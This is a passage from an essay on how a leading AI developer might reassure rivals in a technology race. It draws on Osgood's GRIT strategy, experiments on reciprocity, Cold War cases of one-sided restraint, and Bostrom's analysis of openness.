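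Gorbachev complained that the United States would not share even oil-drilling technology. Sharing it would have been a low-risk test for both sides, because oil equipment was worth far less than a missile shield and sharing it would not have left the United States open to attack. It would not have proved that the Americans would one day share SDI, since a country that planned to exploit its lead could have shared oil equipment too. But the refusal gave Gorbachev an easy reason to dismiss the larger promise.

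## Small steps that invite a reply

Gorbachev's complaint about oil-drilling equipment suggests that rivals can also build trust by starting small. The American psychologist Charles Osgood had proposed a strategy based on this idea in *An Alternative to War or Surrender* (1962). He thought one side could reverse the arms race by making a series of small concessions and inviting the other to reciprocate. He called this Graduated and Reciprocated Initiatives in Tension Reduction, or GRIT. President John F. Kennedy knew the book, according to *Bold Initiatives Reduce Tensions 50 Years Ago and Today*, an article from Harvard's Belfer Center.

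### How GRIT works

A leader that follows Osgood's rules does the following.

1. It announces in public that it is starting a deliberate series of steps to reduce tension, and says what the first step will be and when it will happen.
2. It takes the step on schedule, whether or not the rival has promised anything in return.
3. It invites the rival to respond but does not demand a response.
4. It chooses steps that the rival can check.
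5. It continues for a while even if nobody responds, because a suspicious rival may need to see several steps before it believes in any of them.
6. It keeps the means to retaliate in case the rival tries to take advantage.
7. It takes larger steps if the rival reciprocates and smaller ones if it does not.

The announcement matters because rivals can easily misread restraint. If a company quietly delays a product, they will probably assume that the product doesn't work. That explanation is harder to believe if the company announced the delay months earlier as part of a plan. The schedule matters because a concession that depends on a rival's promise is only an offer, and both sides may wait forever for the other to commit.

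Suppose the leading AI developer announces in March that it will let outside experts test its next model for a month before release, starting in June, and invites other developers to do something similar. In June it lets the testers in, even though nobody has replied. If a rival then opens its own model to testers, the leader might extend the next test to two months. If the rival instead uses the month to rush out a competing model, the leader can shorten the next test or drop it.

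In a talk to a student peace group at Harvard, Osgood gave a working definition of a suitable step. According to a news report, *Osgood Urges Tocsin to Continue Pursuit* (1961), it covered military, cultural, economic and diplomatic moves that were peaceful in themselves and that the other side could match with similar moves. One example was withdrawing from some foreign bases. Another was making the American early warning system work in both directions, which would show that the United States did not intend to strike first. The second step is a credible signal, since only a country planning a surprise attack would lose much by it.

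Most small steps reveal less, because an exploiter can cooperate while the stakes are low, as in Kydd's game, and wait for a step worth exploiting. GRIT does not fully solve this problem. The early steps can show each side whether the other will respond at all, but not how it will behave once the steps are large.

### How GRIT differs from tit-for-tat

GRIT resembles tit-for-tat, a strategy that Anatol Rapoport formulated, as Kopelman recalls in a tribute to him. A tit-for-tat player cooperates in the first round and then copies the other player's previous move. After the first round, the player offers nothing new and waits for the other side to improve. An unconditional cooperator cooperates in every round, whatever the other side does.

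| Situation | Unconditional cooperation | Tit-for-tat | GRIT |
|---|---|---|---|
| First move | Cooperates fully | Cooperates fully | Takes a small step that it has announced |
| The rival cooperates | Continues | Cooperates | Takes a larger step |
| The rival carries on as before | Continues | Races | Takes a few more small steps, then cuts back |
| The rival takes advantage | Continues | Races | Retaliates enough to undo the rival's gain, and leaves the offer open |

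The difference matters most when a race is already under way. Suppose two developers with the payoffs from the table in the first section are racing, and both play tit-for-tat. Each copies the other's last move, so they keep racing and each get 4 a round. If the leader holds back once, it gets 0 in that round, and the laggard holds back in the next. But if the leader has gone back to copying, it races in that next round, because the laggard raced in the one before. From then on they take turns holding back and never do so in the same round.

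If the leader holds back for two rounds in a row, both sides hold back in the second round, and both can then return to copying. The leader loses 4 in one round and gains 6 in every round after it. This supports Osgood's rule that the initiator should not give up after a single unanswered step. But holding back twice works only if the laggard copies. Against a laggard that always races, the leader would lose 4 every time it held back at full stakes, so it makes sense to start with steps that risk much less.

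### The trouble with unconditional kindness

In the 1960s, psychologists began to test such strategies by having people play repeated games against a partner whose moves the experimenter had scripted. Much of this work took place at Teachers College, Columbia University, where the US Navy's research office paid Morton Deutsch to study how adversaries could get each other to cooperate.

Keiffer and Deutsch, in *The Effects of Strategy and Reward Structure on the Development of Cooperation*, recruited 192 people from the college and from the actors' union in New York. The participants played versions of the prisoner's dilemma for pennies and typically took home about $2.50. They played 30 rounds with each of three scripted partners, and believed that each partner was a different person. One partner always cooperated, one played tit-for-tat and one never cooperated. The participants also played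 another 30 rounds with one another.

Before each round, the players wrote down what they expected the other to do, so Keiffer and Deutsch could tell exploitation from self-defence. A player who expected cooperation and still refused to cooperate was taking advantage, while one who refused because they expected refusal may only have been protecting themselves. In five of the six versions of the game, players took advantage most often when their partner always cooperated and least often when their partner played tit-for-tat. Keiffer and Deutsch think this is because tit-for-tat is more informative, since it rewards cooperation and punishes refusal.

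The sixth version presented the payoffs in a way that encouraged players to cooperate from the start. Players cooperated most with the unconditional cooperator, which rewarded the cooperation they were already offering. A leader could therefore be generous with a rival that already wanted to cooperate, but it would have to know that the rival wanted to.

These results are less solid than they look from the number of recruits. Players thought they were meeting a new partner every 30 rounds, but the order of the partners affected how they played. Keiffer and Deutsch therefore analysed only the first 30 rounds, which left six people or groups for each combination of game and strategy. The strategy they compared with tit-for-tat was also a modest benchmark, because players did not cooperate with it more than with real people to a statistically significant degree.

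Keiffer and Deutsch list several earlier experiments in which selfish or competitive players also exploited a partner who cooperated whatever they did. These include one by Shure, Meeker and Hansford, reported in *The effectiveness of pacifist strategies in bargaining games* (1965). Keiffer and Deutsch also describe a 1960 study by Solomon that used the same three strategies. Its participants cooperated most with the partner who matched their behaviour, and liked that partner best.

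A 1967 experiment by Deutsch and colleagues, which Keiffer and Deutsch summarise, tested how a cooperative player should respond to a hostile one. A scripted partner retaliated, responded with kindness, or did neither, and players cooperated most with the partner who did neither. In Deutsch's view, the best response to hostility is to avoid returning it without letting the other player gain from it.

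*Techniques of Inducing Cooperation Between Adversaries* (Deutsch, 1967) reports that he then repeated the experiment. The first study had an uneven mix of men and women, and he had discarded many players who were so cooperative that they never saw how their partner responded to hostility. The results had also matched his expectations so well that he worried the experimenters might have influenced them, so he automated the procedure. The second study produced much the same results, with one exception. In some conditions, called "Reformed Sinner", the partner began aggressively and then changed its ways. A reformed partner that answered hostility with kindness got less cooperation than in the first study.

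This is useful to a leader that has been racing hard and now wants to stop. Its rival has seen the aggressive phase and may not be impressed by sudden kindness. Deutsch's results also qualify Osgood's rule about retaliation. In a technology race, a leader can respond to betrayal by attacking the rival's laboratories or by no longer sharing with the rival. The second response denies the rival its reward without giving it a new reason for fear.

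### Tests of GRIT itself

None of these strategies was quite GRIT, because the scripted partner neither announced a plan nor started small. Pilisuk and Skolnick tried to add these features in *Inducing Trust* (1968), using a simulated arms race in which players could convert missiles into factories. One scripted partner was slightly more conciliatory than the player had been, and in some conditions it honestly announced its moves in advance. Conciliatory moves combined with honest announcements led to more cooperation than ordinary pairs of players achieved, but a partner that simply matched the player's moves also did well. The experiment is therefore clearer evidence for responsive strategies in general than for GRIT over tit-for-tat.

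Svenn Lindskold, another American psychologist, studied the question for much of the 1970s and 1980s. In *Inducing Cooperation by Groups and Individuals* (1978), he and Collins compared GRIT with tit-for-tat and other scripted strategies, and GRIT did best with both groups and individuals. His literature review of the same year found the laboratory evidence for Osgood's rules broadly favourable. But much of that evidence came from experiments on single elements of the strategy, such as an honest promise or a partner with the power to punish. A strategy can fail even if each part works alone, for example if a rival treats a retaliation as proof that the earlier concessions were a trick.

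Another limitation of scripted partners is that real people don't follow scripts. Santa-Barbara (1971), in *Modes of Conflict Resolution and Stable Outcomes*, looked instead at what real pairs did before they settled into lasting cooperation or conflict. The pairs that came to cooperate showed a pattern he called "cautious trust". One player cooperated more often than the other, which signalled good intentions, but players also retaliated when their partners refused to cooperate. Pairs that ended in conflict lacked the retaliation, sent the wrong signals, or both. Santa-Barbara concluded that what players did mattered more than their personalities. He did not assign players to behave this way, though, so those who did may have had partners who were easier to win over.

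A technology leader would want to know whether conciliation works better when it comes from the stronger side. Deutsch designed an experiment to test this, but he was still collecting data when he wrote his 1967 report. Players would have more power than a scripted partner, less power or the same amount, and the partner would respond to hostility with kindness, retaliation or neither. In a separate bargaining study described in the report, people bluffed somewhat more when power was unequal, which would make offers from either side harder to believe.

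Lindskold's work gives some support to the view that strength helps. He argued that people are more likely to see conciliation as a choice when it comes from someone who could have used force, since a weak player who cooperates may have no alternative. But the leader in a race may not get the full advantage. In the laboratory, a player's power usually stays fixed during the game, so the power shift problem does not arise.

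### An AI race in the laboratory

*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026) comes closer to the problem AI developers face. The researchers recruited people online, paired them and told each to act as a company racing for technological supremacy. Their main analysis covers 338 participants, with an average age of 28.5.

In each round, each player chose between safe development, which moved them forward one step, and unsafe development, which moved them forward one and a half. Unsafe development also earned more in that round. Each player got 2 units if both chose unsafe and 1 unit if both chose safe. If only one chose unsafe, that player got 2.4 and the other got 0.6. The race lasted at least five rounds, after which every round had a 20% chance of being the last. The player who was ahead at the end won 100 units, worth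 £2, and tied players split the prize.

A winner who had chosen unsafe in any round could lose all their earnings from the race. The chance of this was the share of rounds in which they had chosen unsafe, multiplied by a maximum risk of 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group. In the 60% group, for example, a winner who chose unsafe half the time had a 30% chance of losing everything. Tied players faced the same kind of risk, but losers did not, and neither player was affected by the other's accident.

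These rules made it hard to stay safe. In a race of nine rounds, the expected length, two players who always chose safe would get 59 units each. But a player who chose unsafe just once against a safe opponent would win the whole prize. Even with a maximum risk of 60%, that player would have less than a 7% chance of losing the prize, and would get about 103 units on average.

On average, players chose unsafe 58% of the time. Fernández Domingos and Han had registered two main hypotheses in advance, and the data supported neither. They expected people to play more safely when the maximum risk was 90% than when it was 60%, but both groups chose unsafe 56% of the time. They also expected people's willingness to accept risky gambles, measured in a separate task, to predict unsafe play, but it didn't. They later added the group with a 10% maximum risk, which chose unsafe 64% of the time.

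The more interesting results come from unplanned analyses. Players were more likely to choose unsafe if their opponent had just done so. In the fullest versions of the main analysis, the odds of an unsafe choice were then about 1.8 times as high (a coefficient of about 0.6). A player otherwise equally likely to choose either option would choose unsafe about 65% of the time. Strictly, this estimate applies to players who had just played safe themselves and were neither unusually far ahead nor behind.

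The effect looks weaker in another of their models, which allows each pair to have its own general level of unsafe play. The coefficient drops to 0.28 and narrowly misses the usual threshold for statistical significance. Some of the apparent copying may therefore be due only to certain pairs being reckless throughout. The analysis also cannot fully separate the effect of an opponent's last move from the effect of earlier events in the race.

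The evidence about falling behind is weaker than the paper's title implies. Players who were behind did choose unsafe moves more often than those who were ahead. After a round in which both players had chosen safe moves, a bigger lead went with fewer unsafe choices, but this result was barely statistically significant in one of the two fullest models and not significant in the other. Players who had just made an unsafe choice did not show the same pattern. Winners also played unsafe more often than losers, which is unsurprising because unsafe moves are faster in this game.

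If players copy each other, a leader that plays safe makes it more likely that the laggard will too. But the leader's lead may work against this, because being behind tempts the laggard to take risks. A cautious leader might get the best response from a rival that is close enough not to feel desperate.

Fernández Domingos and Han also built a model in which four kinds of player compete and the more successful strategies spread. One kind always plays safe and another never does. A third opens with a safe move and then copies its opponent, and the fourth opens with an unsafe move and then copies. When the maximum risk is 60%, the fourth strategy is the most successful. Two players who follow it will race to the end, even though either would answer a safe move with a safe move. They only need one player to make the first safe move, which is the step GRIT calls for.

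The model does not include a GRIT player, though, and nobody in the experiment was told to make a conciliatory first move. Players could not announce a plan or invite a reply, so when an opponent played safe, they had to guess whether the opponent was making an offer or just avoiding risk. The experiment is therefore weak evidence of how people would respond to deliberate, well-explained restraint.

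Another important difference is that risk in this game was private, so a player who chose safe removed their own risk of an accident entirely. If an AI accident could harm everyone, a leader that slowed down would still be exposed to the laggard's mistakes, so it would gain less safety by acting alone. But the laggard would benefit from the leader's caution, which might make it more willing to reply.

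### From students to governments and companies

At most a few dollars were at stake in these experiments, and people may behave differently when the stakes are higher. In a bargaining study that Deutsch ran with other psychologists at eight sites in Europe and the United States, people cooperated more when they bargained for money than when they bargained for points. Higher stakes therefore do not always make people more ruthless, but comparing points with pocket money provides very little evidence about a race for billions of dollars or for military superiority.

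Members of a government or company may also disagree about whether to trust a rival. Keiffer and Deutsch had some participants play in teams of three that had to agree on every move. The teams exploited their opponents somewhat more than individuals did, but the difference was not statistically significant, and the experiment had so few teams that it could easily have missed a real one. In any case, three people playing together for an hour are a poor substitute for a company with investors or a government facing an election.

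The structure of the games matters more than who plays them. In a standard repeated prisoner's dilemma, every round starts afresh, so a player who exploits a concession gains some money but no extra power. A developer that exploits a rival's pause may get a better system, which it can use to build the next one. The 2026 experiment captures part of this because steps accumulate, but a player who fell behind could still catch up by making the same choices the leader had made.

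If people in the laboratory exploit unconditional kindness for pennies, with no history of hostility between them, it would be rash to expect better of companies or states that already distrust each other. It is less certain that strategies that respond to the other side would succeed outside the laboratory, because they require each player to know what the other has done. The experimenters truthfully told players this immediately after every round. An AI developer may not find out for months that a rival has shortened its safety tests, and by then the developer may have taken several more conciliatory steps.

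## Three cases of one-sided restraint in the Cold War

Both the United States and the Soviet Union tried one-sided restraint. President Kennedy announced a halt to atmospheric nuclear tests in 1963, Mikhail Gorbachev made a series of concessions from 1985 to 1988, and President George H. W. Bush began withdrawing short-range nuclear weapons in 1991. Kennedy and Bush led the stronger side, while Gorbachev led the side that was falling behind.

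### Kennedy's halt to atmospheric tests

In June 1963 the United States had many more nuclear warheads and long-range bombers than the Soviet Union. In a speech at American University in Washington on 10 June, Kennedy asked Americans to re-examine their attitude to the Soviet Union and the Cold War. According to the U.S. Department of State, he also said that the United States would not test nuclear weapons in the atmosphere as long as other states did not, and would not be the first to resume testing.

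The United States gave up little when Kennedy halted atmospheric tests. It and the Soviet Union had both finished large series of them in 1962, and it could go on testing underground. Other countries could easily check that Kennedy was keeping his word, because an explosion in the atmosphere scatters radioactive debris over long distances. He could also resume atmospheric tests as soon as another country held one.

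The Soviet government responded within days. It broadcast a translation of the whole speech and let the state-controlled press reprint it, according to the JFK Library's *Nuclear Test Ban Treaty*. It also stopped jamming Western radio that month, Time later reported. Five days after the speech, Premier Nikita Khrushchev ordered a halt to strategic bomber production, and within ten days the two sides agreed to install a "hotline" between their capitals, according to a 1987 article in Clinton St. Quarterly. On 25 July the two countries and the United Kingdom agreed on the Limited Test Ban Treaty, which banned tests in the atmosphere, under water and in outer space. Their foreign ministers signed it on 5 August, according to the Council on Foreign Relations. Khrushchev told the American negotiator, Averell Harriman, that Kennedy's speech was the best by any president since Roosevelt.

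The sociologist Amitai Etzioni called this sequence "the Kennedy experiment" and thought it stopped because it had succeeded too well. In the passages that Clinton St. Quarterly quotes, he explains that the Soviets reciprocated and then began to offer initiatives of their own, so Washington had to keep responding or spoil the new mood. West Germany objected more and more bitterly, the administration thought Western hopes were running too high, and an election year was approaching. By autumn the exchange had stalled. According to the Belfer Center article, Etzioni missed further steps under President Johnson, including matching cuts in defence budgets, in the production of nuclear material for weapons and in the troops facing each other in Central Europe.

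Khrushchev already wanted a test ban treaty before Kennedy's gesture, so it is hard to credit the gesture with the treaty. According to American University's *JFK's AU Speech* (2013), he had written to Kennedy months earlier that it was time to end nuclear tests "once and for all". The Arms Control Association's *Five Decades Since JFK's Call for a Nuclear Test Ban Treaty* reports that leaders on both sides had been seeking limits on testing for more than six years. In the speech announcing the halt, Kennedy also said that high-level talks would soon begin in Moscow, so the Soviets had agreed to the talks before they heard about the halt. The Cuban missile crisis of the previous October had also frightened both governments. And the negotiators made agreement much easier by leaving out underground tests, so that neither side had to admit inspectors.

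It is also doubtful that Kennedy was running an experiment. His national security adviser, McGeorge Bundy, said he had not heard of GRIT until decades later and that Kennedy had planned no initiatives beyond the speech. Bundy's account fits poorly with the Belfer Center's claim that Kennedy knew Osgood's book, although Kennedy could have read it without telling him. Either way, Khrushchev could respond only to what Kennedy said and did.

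The bomber halt and the end of jamming are better evidence for Etzioni's reading than the treaty, because they followed the speech so quickly and nobody had spent years negotiating them. But the Soviet Union was already relying more on missiles than on bombers, so Khrushchev may have given up as little as Kennedy had. The speech probably helped two governments conclude a deal that both already wanted. It did not end the arms race. Both countries kept testing underground, and the Soviets began jamming again within hours of invading Czechoslovakia in 1968.

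### Gorbachev's test moratorium

In 1985 the United States was pulling ahead of the Soviet Union. President Reagan had begun modernising US nuclear forces in 1981, reviving a bomber programme and planning new land- and sea-based missiles. He had since added the missile defence programme that he would offer to share at Reykjavik. Soviet modernisation had slowed, and the country began only one new missile programme in the 1980s, according to Bidgood and Revill (2026) in *Arms Control in a Time of Mistrust*, a study for the United Nations Institute for Disarmament Research.

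Less than five months after taking office, Gorbachev announced that the Soviet Union would stop testing nuclear weapons from 6 August 1985 until the end of the year, and for longer if the United States stopped too. He renewed the moratorium several times and kept to it until the Americans tested in February 1987.

American seismologists could detect most large underground explosions, but small ones were harder to tell from earthquakes. In December 1985 Gorbachev wrote to Reagan that American inspectors would be welcome in the Soviet Union if the United States joined the halt in testing. Time noted that the Soviets had refused for 25 years to let foreigners near their most sensitive military sites. But the Soviet Union could resume testing at any time, and many American officials remembered that Khrushchev had abruptly ended an earlier moratorium.

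The United States conducted more than 20 tests during Gorbachev's moratorium. Instead of stopping, it invited Soviet experts to observe a test in Nevada. Gorbachev's private letter had reached Washington only a day before he announced the moratorium publicly, and American officials took this as a sign that he wanted publicity more than an agreement. They rushed out the invitation before his announcement, as a "counter to the Soviet ploy", and the Soviet news agency dismissed it as a distraction.

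Doubts about Gorbachev's sincerity had some basis. Several American officials believed the Soviet Union had carried out unusually many tests just before it stopped. Reagan told reporters that the Soviets had finished their tests and wanted to prevent the United States from catching up. A year later, analysts at FBIS (1986), the US government service that monitored foreign broadcasts, thought Gorbachev's latest extension of the test halt was aimed mainly at Reagan's critics in Western Europe and the United States.

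But the United States would probably have refused to stop testing even if it had trusted Gorbachev. He argued that nobody could upgrade nuclear weapons without testing them, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Gorbachev Extends Nuclear Test Moratorium Till Jan. 1*. The United States objected for that very reason, because it was in the middle of an upgrade. In December 1985 Reagan decided that the country would have to keep testing for as long as it relied on nuclear weapons. Some of his officials also suspected that Gorbachev wanted to hold back American missile defence, and a Soviet paper written before the Reykjavik summit does list test limits as a way to constrain beam weapons and weapons in space. So on testing, the United States preferred to race even if the Soviet Union held back.

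By December 1986 Moscow was warning that it "cannot show unilateral restraint indefinitely" (Los Angeles Times, 1986). Yet the moratorium may have had a slower effect. Soviet and American experts met six times between July 1986 and July 1987 to discuss testing. In 1988 they visited each other's test sites and carried out a joint verification experiment, and in 1990 the two countries ratified two 1970s treaties limiting the size of underground explosions. Collins (1998), in *GRIT, Gorbachev and the end of the Cold War*, examines Gorbachev's concessions as a case of Osgood's strategy. Bidgood and Revill quote Collins's conclusion that by keeping up the ban despite American resistance, the Soviets began to break down Western suspicion. That is plausible but hard to prove, because Gorbachev was making many other changes at the time.

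### The troop cuts of December 1988

On 7 December 1988 Gorbachev told the United Nations that the Soviet Union would cut its armed forces by 500,000 troops within two years, whatever the West did. It would withdraw six tank divisions from East Germany, Czechoslovakia and Hungary and disband them. It would also bring home assault troops and river-crossing units.

This was a much better signal than the moratorium. The Soviet Union was falling behind in wealth and technology, but it had far more tanks in Europe than the North Atlantic Treaty Organization (NATO), so Gorbachev was giving up part of a real lead. A government that hoped to invade Western Europe would have needed those tanks and river-crossing units, while one that wanted only to defend itself could spare them. Western governments could watch the divisions leave, and the Soviet Union could not rebuild them quickly. NATO did not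 have to cancel anything in return.

In Kydd's reassurance game, some gestures build much more trust than others. Suppose Western officials initially see a 30% chance that the Soviet leader is a security-seeker. They think 90% of security-seekers would declare a test moratorium, but so would 80% of exploiters who had just finished their tests. Seeing the moratorium raises their trust to only about 33%. Now suppose only half of security-seekers would disband the tank divisions, but just 10% of exploiters would. Seeing the cuts raises trust from 30% to about 68%. The numbers are invented, but they illustrate how a gesture can be convincing even if many well-meaning leaders would not make it.

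Western opinion became much warmer after the speech, although the new Bush administration was slower to respond. It took office in January 1989 and spent months reviewing its policy before proposing in May that both sides cut their troops in Europe. NATO and the Soviet bloc signed a treaty limiting conventional forces in November 1990.

The cuts deserve only part of the credit. The superpowers had signed a treaty eliminating their intermediate-range missiles in December 1987, and Soviet troops had begun to leave Afghanistan in 1988. When a reporter asked Reagan in Moscow that spring whether he still thought the Soviet Union was an evil empire, he said he had been talking about "another time, another era", as *Geneva to Moscow* recounts. Gorbachev was also much better known by then than in 1985. The troop cuts might have met with more suspicion in his first months in office, and the moratorium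 might have met with less in 1988.

### The nuclear initiatives of 1991

By September 1991 the American lead was enormous. The Soviet Union had lost its Eastern European allies, its economy was failing, and in August hardliners had briefly held Gorbachev captive while trying to seize power. The United States had just demonstrated its precision weapons in the Gulf War.

On 27 September Bush announced on television that the United States would withdraw most of its tactical nuclear weapons, the shorter-range ones meant for use on a battlefield or at sea, and destroy many of them. He would do so whether or not the Soviets followed, but he invited them to take similar steps. Gorbachev announced his own measures on 5 October. The table summarises the main pledges listed by Bidgood and Revill. START is the Strategic Arms Reduction Treaty, which the two countries had signed that July.

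| Weapons | Bush, 27 September 1991 | Gorbachev, 5 October 1991 |
|---|---|---|
| Short-range weapons on land | Eliminate all ground-launched ones | Eliminate nuclear artillery shells, mines and warheads for tactical missiles; withdraw air-defence warheads and eliminate some |
| Tactical weapons at sea | Remove from surface ships and attack submarines; destroy many and store the rest | Remove from surface ships and multipurpose submarines; destroy some and store the rest |
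| Long-range bombers | Take off alert | Take off alert and store their nuclear weapons |
| Long-range land-based missiles | Take those due for removal under START off alert; cancel two mobile programmes | Take 503 off alert; stop developing a small mobile missile; cap the number of rail-based launchers |
| Short-range missiles for aircraft | Cancel new models | Stop developing a modified missile for heavy bombers |

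Gorbachev also promised to go below the START limits and to stop nuclear tests for a year. Bush announced further cuts on 28 January 1992, and Boris Yeltsin, president of the new Russian state, responded the next day. According to Koch's *The Presidential Nuclear Initiatives of 1991-1992*, the American nuclear stockpile fell by half between 1990 and 1994, its largest reduction in so short a time.

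Bush handled his announcement more carefully than Gorbachev had handled his in 1985. An American diplomat briefed Gorbachev that morning, and Bush telephoned him before going on television. The two men had also known each other for years and had recently cooperated against Iraq's invasion of Kuwait.

The United States gave up weapons it hardly wanted. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Global Nuclear Threat Eased, Hardly Ended*, it had developed tactical nuclear weapons chiefly to offset the Soviet advantage in troops and conventional arms. By 1991 that advantage was disappearing. The US Navy was already interested in taking nuclear cruise missiles off its surface ships. When the Pentagon first proposed withdrawing only naval weapons, Bush asked for something broader because he wanted to be seen leading on disarmament.

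The Soviet Union also had reasons to cut that had little to do with Bush's gesture. Gorbachev had been urging many of these measures for years, and his new defence minister had proposed a ban on tactical nuclear weapons earlier that month, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Bush Acted to Help Gorbachev Control A-Arms*. A Soviet official estimated that the measures would save about 11 billion roubles. Thousands of nuclear artillery shells were also scattered across the European half of a country that was breaking up. This was probably Bush's main worry, but it isn't clear how far Gorbachev shared it. Several senior Soviet officials still doubted that the American offer was genuine, and Gorbachev's side had to win them over. Bush's move seems to have given Gorbachev an argument to use against these sceptics for cuts he already favoured.

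Neither side could check whether the other kept its word. Corin's *Presidential Nuclear Initiatives* explains that the pledges were politically but not legally binding and included no verification. Some were also easy to reverse. The United States promised to keep tactical weapons off its ships in "normal circumstances", which implied that it might put them back in a crisis, according to the Arms Control Association's *The Presidential Nuclear Initiatives (PNIs) on Tactical Nuclear Weapons at a Glance*. American officials later accused Russia of failing to carry out all of its pledges, especially those on ground-launched weapons. Without agreed inspections, Russia could not easily have proved them wrong even if it had complied.

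Forgoing verification let the two sides move quickly. Bush and Gorbachev exchanged pledges in eight days, while START, which provided for inspections, had taken about a decade. The United States could accept the risk because it kept a huge long-range arsenal and had little use for the weapons it gave up. A leader that gave up something it needed would have to be much more careful.

Bidgood and Revill suggest that one-sided measures may work better once the development or production of weapons has levelled off. The United States and the Soviet Union had both finished most of their modernisation by 1991, whereas in 1985 the United States was only halfway through. They also think rivals need a fair amount of trust to interpret a gesture correctly. They acknowledge that both suggestions come from a handful of cases, but neither is encouraging for AI, where developers are improving their systems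 quickly and many distrust one another.

### Forty years of moves and replies

Famous cases can mislead because people forget most of the gestures that nobody answered. In *Three-Way Street* (1990), Goldstein and Freeman tried to avoid this problem by studying four decades of relations among the United States, the Soviet Union and China. They wanted to know whether great powers behave as theories of reciprocity predict, or whether those theories hold only in games.

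They used event data, which researchers compile by reading news reports and scoring what each government does to another on a scale from very hostile to very friendly. A border clash gets a low score and a trade agreement a high one. Adding up the scores for each period produces six series for three countries, one for each country's behaviour towards each of the other two.

Goldstein and Freeman analysed these series using vector autoregression, a statistical method that predicts each series from its own past and the past of all the others. If the United States becomes friendlier in March and the Soviet Union does so in April, the Soviet change might be a reply, or it might be part of a trend that began in January. The method tests whether American behaviour in March helps to predict Soviet behaviour in April after accounting for earlier Soviet behaviour. The analyst can then simulate a single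 friendly act and trace how the other governments would usually react over the following months.

According to its publisher's description, Goldstein and Freeman's *Three Way Street* found that the three countries it studied did reciprocate between 1948 and 1989, and that relations had improved in recent decades in a pattern of "two steps forward, one step back". This suggests that rivals usually notice conciliatory moves, which is encouraging for a leader considering one. It also supports Osgood's advice to continue after a setback, because a leader that stopped at the first backward step would have abandoned many of the exchanges that eventually improved relations.

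Later statistical work on the same three countries, however, found a mix of reciprocity and bureaucratic routine, with governments often repeating what they had done the month before. A rival might therefore fail to answer a single concession because it is slow to change course, even if it isn't hostile. Some pairs of countries also responded to each other differently from others. *Great-Power Cooperation Under Conditions of Limited Reciprocity* (1995) builds on these results to model relations between the United States and China, treating reciprocity as limited.

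Event data have their own weaknesses. The scores are based on newspaper reports, so they leave out secret weapons programmes and private assurances, and they combine very different acts into one number. The study found that friendly acts usually led to friendlier replies, which is strong evidence that great powers can respond to each other's cooperation. It is much weaker evidence about how they would respond to a large concession in a race for a decisive technology, where a rival might keep its own weapon or take the chance to get permanently ahead.

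The test moratorium shows how a gesture can change opinions without changing policy. Goldstein and Freeman assessed it separately and concluded, in a passage that Bidgood and Revill quote, that it improved the Soviet Union's image among the American public, US allies and a few of Reagan's officials. The administration as a whole still refused to stop testing.

### Was the Soviet Union simply exhausted?

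Many people in the West think American strength ended the arms race by forcing the Soviet Union to give up. If that is right, the Soviet concessions of the late 1980s were a retreat, and it would be a mistake to draw lessons from them about reassuring a rival that can still compete.

There is much truth in this. The Soviet economy was in serious trouble, and cuts to the army and to weapons production saved money. But Wittner points out in *Reagan and Nuclear Disarmament* that former Soviet leaders, including Gorbachev, have denied that American military power overawed them, though they had an obvious motive not to admit defeat. Still, economic weakness does not explain everything Gorbachev did. A poorer Soviet Union could have saved money by cutting its army and relying more on nuclear weapons, which are a cheap way for a weak country to deter a strong one, but Gorbachev offered to cut those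 too.

Exhaustion also explains why the Soviet Union was willing to make concessions better than it explains why the West believed they were sincere. Many Western leaders could see that the Soviet Union was in economic trouble before they trusted it. Forsberg (1999), in *Power, interests and trust*, argues that one can tell the end of the Cold War as a story of growing trust. The troop cuts fit that account better than the moratorium does, because they removed the forces that NATO most feared.

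The claim that Soviet aims had changed is harder to answer. Lebow (1999) reports in *The rise and fall of the Cold War in comparative perspective* that Russian and Western scholars largely agree that Gorbachev's domestic and foreign policies were the immediate cause of the Cold War's end. If a new leader with new aims made the difference, an American concession to his predecessors might have achieved nothing. *Security dilemmas and the end of the Cold War* (1999), a reply to Collins, accepts that GRIT helped to end the military confrontation but adds that the Cold War was not only about the military balance. The two sides also disagreed about political systems and the future of Eastern Europe, and no test halt could have settled those disagreements.

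But a state that has become a security-seeker still has to reassure a rival that remembers how it used to behave, and Gorbachev needed years of concessions to do so. The objection does show that reassurance worked between governments that were already willing to stop. None of the three cases shows a gesture turning an exploiter into a security-seeker.

The objection is weakest for 1963, when the Soviet Union was neither collapsing nor under new leadership, but Kennedy gave up so little that Khrushchev could respond without much trust. In 1991 the United States made large cuts, but the Soviet Union was falling apart, so the objection is strongest there. Neither president gave up something valuable while facing a rival that was strong, ambitious and close behind, which is the situation that worries people in a technology race.

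Unlike a technology leader, the Soviet Union was also getting weaker, so the power shift problem hardly arose. This made Gorbachev's concessions safer to accept than a technology leader's would be, although by Lindskold's argument a leader's concessions would look more like a free choice.

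## What openness about capabilities, plans and methods does to a race

An AI developer that opens its laboratory might reassure a rival, but it might also show the rival how close the race is, or how to catch up. Gorbachev's troop cuts reassured Western governments partly because they could watch the tank divisions leave, and watching did not teach NATO how to build better tanks. The physicist Niels Bohr called for an open world in the 1940s, arguing that rivals should show each other as much as possible, but AI developers who did so might help their rivals catch up.

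### What a developer can reveal

In *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development* (2017), the philosopher Nick Bostrom assessed several kinds of openness separately. The first four rows of the table use his categories, and the last two add the finished model and the developer's conduct.

| What the developer reveals | What a rival learns or gains | How that can change the rival's incentives |
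|---|---|---|
| Goals and plans | What the developer would do if it won | It has less to fear from losing, if it believes the plans |
| Safety methods | How to make its own systems safer | It gives up less speed by being careful |
| Capabilities | Who is ahead, and by how much | It may give up, or cut corners to win |
| Science and code | How to build a similar system | It can catch up, so racing looks more promising |
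| The finished model | The system itself | It gains less by building the same thing first, but can build on what it has |
| Conduct | Whether the developer is keeping its word | It can answer restraint with restraint |

Bostrom favours openness about goals and safety methods. He is wary of openness about science and code, and thinks openness about capabilities could help or harm.

Openness about goals makes losing the race less frightening. In the payoff table in the first section, a developer whose rival races gets 0 if it holds back and 4 if it races too. If the leader publishes a convincing plan to share the benefits of its AI, so that a laggard expects 5 from holding back, the laggard does better to hold back even if the leader races. Bostrom similarly argues that competitors that expect to gain from a rival's success have less reason to put speed before safety. But rivals have little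 reason to believe published goals unless something holds the company to them.

Safety methods are easier to share. A rival that adopts them is less likely to cause an accident that hurts everyone, and if the methods don't make its systems more capable, the leader keeps its lead. Bostrom also expects outsiders to improve the methods. Developers get plenty of feedback on whether their systems work but much less on whether they are safe, so they can more easily fool themselves about safety. His one reservation is that sharing safety research may reveal other secrets. A technique that makes a system follow instructions more reliably, for example, also makes it a better product.

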